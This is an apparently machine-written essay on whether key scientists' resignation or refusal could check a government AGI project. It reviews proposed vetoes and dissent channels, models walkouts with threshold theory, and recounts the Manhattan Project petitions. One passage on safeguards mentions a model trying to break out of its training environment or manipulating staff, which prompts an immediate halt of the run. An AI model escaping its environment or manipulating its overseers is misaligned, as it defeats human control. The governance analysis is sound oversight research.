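# Resignation and refusal by key scientists as a check on a government AGI project

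## What the check is and which safeguards it stands behind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, but a government could try too. A state AGI project is a government-owned or government-directed programme to build AGI, including one formed by taking control of private companies. The designers of such a project could give a board, an officer or a team a formal veto, a written power to stop a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or the deployment of a finished model. Political or military leaders could then override the veto by ignoring or abolishing it.

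Even then, the leaders would need people who know how to do the work, and those people could leave or refuse. That possibility is a residual check, meaning a limit on leaders that remains after an override. It has no legal force, so its strength depends on how much the project would lose, and how soon, if its key staff stopped working. Key staff are the people whose loss would delay the project by months or more because their knowledge is hard to replace.

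### Two forms of state control

The most familiar proposal for a government AGI project is a single centralized project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects these remarks and argues that the nuclear comparison is leading AI policy astray.

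*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is based on a year of research into what a national project would take, including interviews with more than 100 specialists. It recommends a new, heavily secured data centre and a counterintelligence operation from the first day, but leaves open whether the government should nationalize the AI companies or contract with them. Harris and Harris also expect the government to recognize the need for a project suddenly, which suggests that officials would write its safeguards in a hurry.

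The other form, which analysts call soft nationalization, leaves the companies in private hands while the government tightens control over them step by step. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lays out a likely American sequence. The government first gains visibility through reporting and model testing, then a say over particular training runs and releases. Classified development, secure facilities and government claims on computing capacity come next. Outright seizure follows only if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes. The line between the two forms is blurry. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial resources, to steer so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The other companies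 would still be privately owned but could no longer do their main work. Whether courts and Congress would allow this is disputed.

A single project makes the government the only employer at the frontier, so a researcher who quits gives up frontier work as well as the job. Where several companies survive under state control, researchers may be able to move between them, and their managers may side with the staff.

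### How far governments had gone by December 2026

No government had announced a state AGI project by early December 2026. A secret one could exist, but the public record suggests looser arrangements in both the United States and China.

American official language makes this harder to see. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" he announced five days later is therefore a task force on AI in general, and it builds nothing. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that it has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and that its charter also covers plans for responding to AI threats. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and by July 2026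 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). But its purpose is to apply AI to scientific problems, using the Energy Department's national laboratories together with industry and universities.

Pressure on the companies has grown faster than any public programme. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over its terms of service. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, treats this episode as the start of a longer contest. A June executive order created a voluntary channel through which companies give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, but it did not introduce licensing. The government also temporarily restricted access to an Anthropic model, Fable 5, over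 a reported way around its safeguards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September Vice President JD Vance was still presenting the administration as a partner of the companies rather than their regulator. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the new task force, promised in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls* to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate.

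People who closely follow government involvement in AI disagree about how far it will go. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has spent months warning other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized", a remark that Fortune (2026) reported in June. The Cairo Review's analysis, from about the same time, describes the United States as some way from formal nationalization but well into soft nationalization.

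China starts from tighter control, so it has less need to seize AI laboratories. Its officials can steer companies through party channels, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review's analysis adds another reason for restraint, which is that a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. If Chinese leaders reason this way, the prospect of departures already acts as a residual check before anyone has resigned. The evidence that they do is indirect, mainly the emphasis in Chinese policy documents on attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between firms and institutes.

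### The formal vetoes

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the fullest public design for safeguards inside a centralized American project. She based it on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the project should exist. Of its seven safety features, the most relevant here are a board that can say no, emergency pauses, and protected ways for staff to object.

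The board would be civilian-led and made up of technical experts. Congress would give it binding authority by statute, a deliberate break with precedent. The scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 had no such power, and the present Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can require the Energy Department to respond to its recommendations but not to accept them. The AGI board would decide whether the project could train a large model at each new scale of computing power, and whether it could use a trained model for particular kinds of research. It would have no say over strategy or diplomacy, although Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that safety and strategy cannot be fully separated.

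A model would face checkpoints before the main training begins, after it ends, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before it gains access to further systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a sound safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. So the design, if leaders honoured it, would stop the project at some point, which is also when leaders in a race would be most tempted to override it.

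Junior staff could also stop a training run. An engineer who saw signs that a model was trying to break out of its training environment would tell a designated contact, who would halt the run. The project would keep this contact away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Within an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior executive branch official within a few more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume training. The obvious worry is that someone who dislikes the project could sabotage it by claiming a safety concern. A milder version would let staff only request a pause, but Hastings-Woodhouse considers an immediate halt more cautious because nobody can rule out a loss of control that unfolds within hours.

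Staff who see a slower danger would use a dissent channel modeled on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. There, a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examines the technical disagreement and has to reach a decision. A surrogate can argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous, and the objector can appeal. Whistleblower protection would support the channel, but present law has gaps. The US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether the existing statute covers dissent channels. Contractors have protection when they report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

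### How leaders could override them

The design lets the president halt training alone but not resume it alone. An override would let the president do both. Congress could repeal the statute that establishes the board. A president could also declare an emergency and claim authority that outranks the board's, and the training run could finish while judges considered the claim. Safeguards that rest on an executive order are even weaker, since a later order can remove them. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about plans to train the largest models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

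Some overrides would need no formal act. In November 2026 staff at the US centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This falls short of overruling a safety finding, but a board whose members answer quietly to the people they oversee may never issue a veto. Harris and Harris hoped for arrangements like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model for the purpose because, as Gibbons notes, an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

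After an override, courts, legislators and the press could still act, but slowly and without much of the evidence, which would be secret. The staff already work inside the project, so they could act sooner and with more of the evidence. Leaders also need them to carry out training runs, and some of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and which is lost when the person who has it leaves. This leverage depends on AI not having learned to do the work itself.

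### Resignation, refusal and their neighbours

Resignation means leaving the project, alone or with others, quietly or publicly. Refusal means staying in the job while openly declining a particular task, such as starting a training run that the board has forbidden. Both withdraw labour. Threatening either may matter more than doing it, because nobody loses a job if the threat works. Staff's leverage is the loss they can credibly threaten to impose by resigning or refusing.

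Refusal is weaker than the engineer's right to halt a run, which stops everyone. A person who refuses withdraws only their own work, and a manager can look for a replacement. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same distinction when discussing *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*, a 1980 case that established a right to refuse work that a person reasonably fears could cause death or serious injury. A comparable right in an AGI project would excuse the individual but leave the project running.

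Petitions, leaks and whistleblowing differ from resignation and refusal because they do not in themselves withdraw labour from a project. A petition asks leaders to change course, a leaker passes information to outsiders without permission, and a whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger, often through a legally protected channel. Any of these acts may start a process that stops the project, but the people involved can keep working on it in the meantime. An engineer may also resign and publish the reasons, in which case the project loses the engineer's labour and may lose support because of the letter.

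Adam Fefer's guide *Shifting Pillar Loyalties* (2025) offers a way to keep these apart. Fefer wrote for people resisting the erosion of democracy from inside institutions, and distinguishes "breaking" with an institution, by leaving it visibly, from "binding", which means staying to change it. Each can take the form of speaking, acting or standing in the way. Applied to a state AGI project, the grid looks like this:

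| | Speaking | Acting | Standing in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave ("breaking")** | A researcher resigns and publishes the reasons | A former engineer campaigns from outside or goes to court | A whole training team walks out and the run stalls |
| **Stay ("binding")** | An engineer objects in writing to a superior | Staff organize colleagues across several teams | An engineer declines to start the run, or keeps a post so that nobody more compliant fills it |

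Everyone in the top row withdraws some labour. In the bottom row, only people in the right-hand cell can delay the work. The grid leaves out silent resignation because Fefer defines "breaking" as public, although a silent resignation deprives the project of the same skills. Someone in the bottom right cell who refuses and loses the job may be replaced by someone who will not refuse, so a conscientious engineer can have a reason to stay and keep quiet until the decision that matters most.

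### Five questions for every case

Scientists have left or defied state programmes and companies under very different conditions. The same five questions apply to each case:

1. **Were the people hard to replace?** A famous name may be easy to do without, and an obscure specialist may not.
2. **Could they coordinate?** One departure is usually absorbable. A joint one requires people to find each other and trust that the rest will follow.
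3. **Could they leave?** Law, money, immigration status and loyalty to colleagues can all hold a person in place, as can the lack of anywhere else to do the work.
4. **Did they know enough to object?** Secret projects practise compartmentalization, limiting each worker's knowledge to what the worker's own task needs. An engineer may never learn that leaders have overridden a veto.
5. **Did the project change course?** A project can slow down after a resignation for reasons that have nothing to do with it, so the timing alone proves little.

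## When a threat to leave works: bargaining and collective-action theory

The classic account of leaving as a form of pressure is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality go early, and the organization loses the people most likely to complain. Loyalty mattered to Hirschman because it keeps people from leaving long enough for their complaints to have some effect.

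Managers may even be glad to see the critics go. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, observes that the leaders of urban school systems do not suffer when some families leave for private schools, because the leaders' workload shrinks and the most troublesome people depart. Exit also conveys very little, since the number of departures doesn't show why people left or what would have kept them. Leaders who have just overridden a veto might feel the same relief if a few objectors quietly resigned from a secret project.

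Whether a departure hurts leaders or suits them depends on how much it harms the project, which depends largely on how many people leave together. A simple model can consider the leaders' decision first, then the staff's.

### What the leaders weigh

Suppose the staff of a state AGI project say they will leave unless the leaders honour a veto. Call the probability that they carry out the threat *p*, the loss from the resulting delay *L*, and the cost of conceding *C*. Leaders who weigh only these things concede when

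*p* × *L* > *C*

In an example with invented numbers, a safety board has forbidden a training run until engineers finish four more months of tests, and the leaders want to start now. Honouring the veto would delay them by four months, while a mass walkout would delay them by eighteen. They should concede if they put the chance of a walkout above 4/18, or about 22%. So a threat that leaders think will probably not be carried out can still work, provided the demand is small compared with the damage a walkout would do. If the staff demanded a two-year pause instead, the leaders would lose less time by refusing, even if a walkout were certain.

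The *p* in the formula is the leaders' own estimate, so a secret decision to leave gives staff no leverage. They may have plenty if they are bluffing and leaders believe them. *C* includes the four months and also the further demands that leaders may expect if they give in once.

For the threat to work, the staff also have to stay if the leaders concede. If they would walk out anyway with probability *q*, conceding saves the leaders only (*p* − *q*) × *L*. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 40%, that is 1.8 months, too little to justify a four-month pause. Leaders can satisfy staff who demand that they honour one veto, but not staff who refuse to build AGI at all until someone has solved its safety problems, because those staff would be returning to the work they object to.

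### What each member of staff weighs

A person joins a walkout when the expected benefit exceeds the personal cost, given how many others they expect to join. The cost usually falls as more people join, since a project can punish three people more easily than a hundred. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter reduced this calculation to a threshold for each person, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. He applied the model to strikes, among other cases, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

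His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

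In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The same sensitivity appears in less contrived cases than an even spread of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its width. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that his article shifted attention from the average level of interest in acting together to how that interest is distributed. A government that knew only its researchers' average willingness to leave would know very little about the danger of a walkout.

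### An example with 200 key staff

Suppose the project has 200 key staff with the following thresholds, all of them invented:

| Colleagues who must commit first | People with this threshold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 40 |
| 35 | 40 | 80 |
| 70 | 60 | 140 |
| 120 | 30 | 170 |
| Would never leave | 30 | 200 |

Eight people commit to leaving whatever anyone else does. Twelve more will commit if at least five colleagues do, so they join and bring the total to 20. That is enough for the next group, and so on until 170 people have committed. A walkout of that size delays the project by eighteen months.

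Now suppose six of the twelve people in the second row grow more cautious and want fifteen colleagues with them instead of five. Eight people commit, the other six in the second row follow, and the process stops at 14, one short of the next threshold. If only five people had grown more cautious, the count would have reached 15 and continued to 170. If losing 14 people delays the project by a month, the leaders will not accept a four-month delay to keep them.

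The more cautious staff could still end up with a mass walkout. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling found that groups of this kind can have several stable outcomes. Here, both 14 and 170 departures are stable. If 15 people could commit at the same moment, the rest would follow in turn. They could do this through a conditional pledge, in which people sign up to leave only if a stated number of others do, and a trusted colleague announces the result once enough have signed. This can work even if the staff become no braver, because nobody has to go first.

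Other conditions matter too. Each variation on the example below starts again from the original table.

The first obstacle is secrecy, which can stop a walkout without making anyone less willing to leave. Suppose compartmentalization lets each person hear about only half of the commitments. The walkout stops at eight commitments because colleagues know of only four. If people hear about four commitments in five, it stops at 40, because those who need 35 colleagues to commit first know of only 32. Granovetter borrows the term "pluralistic ignorance" for situations like this, where enough people have acted to bring in others but the others do not know it.

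Friendships can affect whether someone joins. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 15 of this person's 20 friends have joined, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins too. A close training team inside a compartmentalized project might therefore act together without the team next door hearing about it. But in simulations, Granovetter's group found that friendships rarely kept a riot going that would otherwise have died out, and usually stopped the fragile one that would otherwise have spread to everyone.

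Legal penalties make joining a walkout riskier. Suppose a new penalty has no effect on the first eight people but makes everyone else wait for three more colleagues to leave than before. The walkout still reaches 170 people. If they wait for four more, it stops at eight. So a government needs to frighten only the early joiners, not all 200 people. Threats can also backfire. Granovetter points out that the arrival of police makes a riot riskier to join but may also make joining more attractive to people with certain convictions.

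Replaceability matters mainly because it lowers *L*. If the leaders can bring in enough substitutes to cut the delay from the same 170-person walkout from eighteen months to five, they concede only when they put the chance of a walkout above 80%. If the delay is three months, they never concede. Staff who foresee this also have less reason to join, so their thresholds rise. Headcount can be misleading, though, because losing fourteen people who include everyone able to rescue a failing training run might set the project back more than losing a hundred of their colleagues.

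### "Someone else will do it"

People also use replaceability to justify staying. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise take the job.

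Glover finds the argument hard to dismiss for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College teaching summary of the essay, he accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but holds that such cases are often misleading because the act has other effects. The scientist could do something more useful elsewhere, while the next applicant might not care about usefulness at all. Taking the job also gives the research some standing among colleagues, whereas refusing it on principle slightly reduces that standing and leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admits that a scientist with no reputation, a large family and hardly any chance of other work may have no good consequentialist reason to refuse.

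Glover's distinction between two kinds of threshold helps with the AGI case. An election has an absolute threshold, so one vote either decides it or changes nothing. In a power shortage, one person's heater may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice, but the hundredths add up. Glover argues that each person is then responsible for a share of the total harm. He imagines 100 bandits who, instead of each stealing one villager's bowl of beans, each take one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers all go without lunch, even though no single bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

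Each engineer's departure may delay an AGI project by a few days. But if the project only needs some minimum crew, a departure matters when staffing is close to that minimum or when it leads others to leave. Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing influence a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency. In the invented example, one person's caution made the difference between 14 departures and 170.

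The argument's bigger weakness is that it holds only when people leave one at a time. A manager may well be able to replace any single engineer within weeks, but could not fill 170 posts from the same small pool of candidates. If all 200 staff reason that their own departure would change nothing, nobody leaves, and the leaders never face the one threat that might have changed their minds.

### "A rival will get there first"

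A race with another country makes every month of delay more harmful, whether a concession or a walkout causes it, so the race does not by itself favour the leaders. If each month of delay does twice as much harm, both *C* and *L* double, and the leaders should still concede once the chance of a walkout passes 22%.

The size of the lead matters more. Suppose the nearest rival is ten months behind and the leaders care above all about finishing first. Conceding a four-month pause keeps them ahead, but an eighteen-month delay caused by resignations does not, so the race gives the staff more bargaining power. If the rival is only two months behind, the pause also loses the race. The leaders then have nothing to gain by conceding and may as well gamble that the staff are bluffing. Staff are also most reluctant to leave in a close race, since many of them will not want to hand the lead to a rival.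 Glover makes a related point about a state in a balance of terror that disarms without considering how others will react. The act may be noble, but nobody can defend it by its consequences if it ends in the state's destruction.

Staff can partly answer the objection by asking for something short and specific, such as the four months of tests. They can also argue that finishing first is worth little if the finished system is out of control. This argument is likely to persuade colleagues more than leaders, who showed by overriding the board that they do not believe the danger is that great.

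### When the cautious people leave

The selection effect is Hirschman's worry about losing the critics, applied to a dangerous project. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less careful. In the example, the failed walkout of 14 lost the leaders a month, but each of the 186 remaining staff either needs at least 15 colleagues to go first or would never leave. Nobody will therefore start a walkout at the next override, and the leaders will face no challenge from their staff.

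*Do you work at an AI lab?* is an online appeal to researchers to quit. One reply advises them to stay, even though its writer thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone. The writer argues that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the risk, and that those who stay can take part when many workers try together to persuade their bosses to pause.

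It is hard to know when that day has come. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, worried about officials who disagreed with the policy but never resigned, because they felt more needed inside as things got worse. People who stay may also change. One contributor to the discussion of *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suggests that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgment. They also tend to overestimate their influence on colleagues and underestimate their colleagues' influence on them. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* argues that most safety work inside the companies either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to. If so, a project loses less caution than it seems to when its safety researchers leave.

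A contributor to *Safety researchers should take a public stance* thinks a researcher's best choice depends on their goal. Someone who mainly wants a ban on AGI has little reason to work at an AI company, but a researcher who believes in gradual improvement may do harm by making a gesture that uses up their influence.

After an override, though, staff who leave give up less influence. The leaders have just ignored a board with legal powers, so they are unlikely to listen to an engineer's private advice. The selection effect is also mostly a problem when people leave a few at a time. If 170 of a project's 200 key staff leave at once, those who stay may be obedient, but the project cannot do much with them for a long time.

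### Quitting loudly or refusing the work

In September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic was drawing wide attention, people concerned about AI safety argued online over whether others should do the same. Some urged researchers to stay instead, openly refuse any work they considered harmful, and leave it to the company to fire them.

They argued mainly that firing a researcher for refusing harmful work hurts the company. The headline would look worse than if the researcher had quit, and the remaining staff, many of whom joined because they thought the leaders were thoughtful people, would trust those leaders less. Managers would therefore try to negotiate first. Refusing is also a convincing sign of sincerity, because the researcher sacrifices something every day by doing it, and it keeps a less scrupulous person out of the job for a while.

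Opponents replied that managers would avoid firing a refuser. A rich company can move the person to a harmless post, keep paying the salary, and wait for a mistake that makes dismissal look reasonable. The company then decides when the refuser leaves, whereas someone who resigns can choose the moment and have a journalist ready. Opponents also doubted that the line between good and bad tasks is clear enough. Much of a safety researcher's work is ambiguous, and a person who refuses all of it just appears not to be working.

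The strongest argument for quitting is that a resignation is simple and everybody can verify it. This fits Granovetter's model well, because people who are waiting for 15 others to act need to be able to count who has acted. When a colleague stays but declines certain tasks, it is hard to tell from outside whether they are resisting or have found a comfortable compromise.

In *paulb's quick takes*, the forum user paulb suggested that worried staff slow the work down as unobtrusively as they can and leave only if the company fires them. Someone replying on the same page preferred open refusal. Covert slowness may delay a project, but it gives staff no bargaining power, because leaders don't know what the staff want and colleagues don't know there is a protest to join. Glover also objected to the idea of a scientist taking a weapons job and working as slowly as possible, on the grounds that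 constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a life and the self-disgust it brings can destroy the moral purpose behind it.

Managers could sideline a dissenter more easily in a secret state project than at a company, because they would have no headlines to fear and colleagues in other compartments might never learn why the person had been moved. Secrecy would also weaken a public resignation, since the person could not lawfully publish the details. Refusal has one advantage over resignation, which is timing. If an engineer declines to start a forbidden run on the morning it is due to begin, moving the engineer to a harmless post does not get the run started. The managers need somebody else who can start it, and if only three people can and all three decline, the run is delayed.

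### Why the real numbers are hard to find

A model like this can show which conditions matter and in which direction, but not how large their effects are. Size matters a great deal here, because one person's caution made the difference between 14 departures and 170. Granovetter warned that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that they depend on the situation rather than being fixed for each person. For example, an engineer who would have left a company over a careless product launch might stay on a government project during an international crisis.

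Knowing how AI researchers in general feel would not be enough to predict whether resignations would spread, either. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random from a city with the same even spread of thresholds as his first example. In 51% of them, nobody or only one person riots, purely because of who happened to turn up. A state project's staff would not even be a random sample, because the government would choose them.

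The model has had one fairly direct test, which Granovetter describes. David Dozier studied the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages, estimated women's thresholds from their background in 18 of them, and used the results to predict the other five. When background explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods. When it explained more than half, the model did far better, and many predictions were nearly perfect, although nobody could have collected some of the background facts in advance. This method can't be used to predict resignations from a state AGI project, because there is no set of past projects from which to estimate the scientists' thresholds.

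## The Manhattan Project: a petition, a departure and the Army's response

The Manhattan Project is the closest historical parallel to a state AGI project. The US Army ran it in secret from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, in what its scientists believed was a race against Germany. Some of them came to object to how their government planned to use the bomb. They had no formal veto, but they could argue, refuse or leave. Almost all of those who objected argued.

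The scientists worked at several sites with little contact between them. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago had worked out how to produce plutonium in a nuclear reactor. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had huge uranium enrichment plants and a smaller research centre, Clinton Laboratories. Physicists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. Most of the organized dissent came from Chicago, perhaps partly because people there had time for it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that the Chicago staff had largely solved their main problems while their colleagues at Los Alamos were still working under time pressure.

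### The Franck Report

In June 1945 the physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven Chicago scientists on the political consequences of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the premise that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because Soviet scientists understood the basic physics and could repeat the work within a few years, and nobody could monopolize the world's uranium. An arms race would therefore begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, unless governments agreed to prevent it. But other countries would hardly trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and then dropped it without warning. The committee wanted the Army to demonstrate the bomb first to United Nations representatives, in a desert or on a barren island.

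The seven also argued that if no agreement was possible, using the bomb early would only start the race sooner, and the United States would do better to wait the five or six years it needed to build a large stockpile. They did not suggest that they might stop work.

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, with a covering memo. The National Security Archive notes that Compton raised doubts about the recommendations but urged Stimson to study them. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's influence, since he told Stimson that it left out considerations it had in fact discussed. Compton also promised a quick opinion from a Scientific Panel on which he sat with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On June 16 the panel replied, in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and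 colleagues, 1945), that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

By then the argument was nearly over. On June 1, ten days before Franck's committee finished writing, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had agreed to recommend using it against Japan as soon as possible. In its reply, the panel, which included some of the project's most important scientists, also sided with the leaders. One of them, Oppenheimer, ran Los Alamos, and his departure would have hurt the project far more than Franck's.

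Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, was the Interim Committee's one dissenter. He wanted to warn Japan first, and he left office on July 1. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* repeats an older account in which Bard made his case to President Truman in person. But Bard later denied that they had met, and according to the National Security Archive, the White House appointment logs support him. No one has identified any effect of his departure.

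### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take atomic power seriously. In the spring of 1945 he tried to reach Roosevelt again, but Roosevelt died before opening Einstein's letter of introduction. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him and turned to his colleagues.

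Szilard's first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 3, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, but Szilard held it back and rewrote it to attract more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated July 17, the day after the first atomic test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it left the decision to Truman and asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities, so a scientist who thought the bomb might eventually be necessary could sign it.

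Szilard did not expect to change the decision. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues that they should put their moral opposition on record, however small the chance of influencing events. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent under the Nazis, and that Americans could protest without risking life or liberty.

None of the petition's signers threatened to stop work if Truman refused. In the earlier bargaining formula, the leaders could therefore put *p*, the chance of a walkout, close to zero, so even an enormous loss from delay would not have persuaded them.

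Szilard had once favoured a stronger measure than a petition. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) contains letters the two men exchanged about him that July. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had employed Szilard at Oxford in the 1930s and remembered him proposing that scientists agree not to work on lethal uses of the chain reaction. This would have been a collective refusal, arranged before any government had a project to protect. The war and the fear of a German bomb made such an agreement hopeless, and Szilard did not revive the idea in his petition.

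Edward Teller, the Los Alamos physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, did mention stopping work. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections, but that he could hardly see himself starting to protest. Szilard had not convinced him, and Teller thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show the public that another war would be fatal.

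### Who signed, and where the petition went

Historians and websites give very different numbers of signatures, mostly because they count different documents. Szilard told Compton that 67 Chicago scientists had signed. The researcher Gene Dannen listed 70 names for the July 17 text, including Szilard's. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, went through the archive file decades later and found about 152 signatures. Eighteen were on a petition dated July 13, 67 on the Chicago text of July 17, and at least 67 on a separate Oak Ridge text that asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. *Unexpected Opposition*, an online history, gives a figure of 88, which matches the author Peter Wyden's figure for Oak Ridge alone, where Gest counted at least 67.

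The signers' positions matter more than their number. Twenty of the 70 people on Dannen's list had "Junior" or "Research Assistant" in their job titles, and about a dozen worked in biology or health. Senior people signed too, including the laboratory's assistant director and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate. But nobody signed at Los Alamos, where scientists were putting the bombs together.

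Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On July 19 he gave it to Compton in an envelope marked for whoever opened the president's mail. Gest reconstructed its route. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer at Oak Ridge, who forwarded it to Groves on July 25, the day the War Department issued the order to drop the first bomb. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on August 1, five days before Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file. Truman was still abroad and never saw it. Stimson had come home on July 30, so his absence does not explain why the petition went no further.

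In 1946 the Interim Committee's secretary, Captain Gordon Arneson, recorded the official reasons for not passing on the petition. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been free to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The second reason relied on a panel whose four members disagreed with the petition.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the Chicago staff thought. At his suggestion, Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gathered 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff, leaving out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. Each person chose one of five options:

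| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
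| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean a harmless explosion offshore or an attack on a naval base, and the voters may not all have understood it the same way. Nichols took advantage of this ambiguity. He quoted the first two results to Groves as evidence that the scientists' papers generally supported the existing plans, and in his memoirs he combined them to say that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding the third option gives the 87% for "some sort of military use" that *Unexpected Opposition* describes as a manipulation. Gest prefers to combine the second and third options, which puts 72% in favour of a demonstration and a new chance to surrender.

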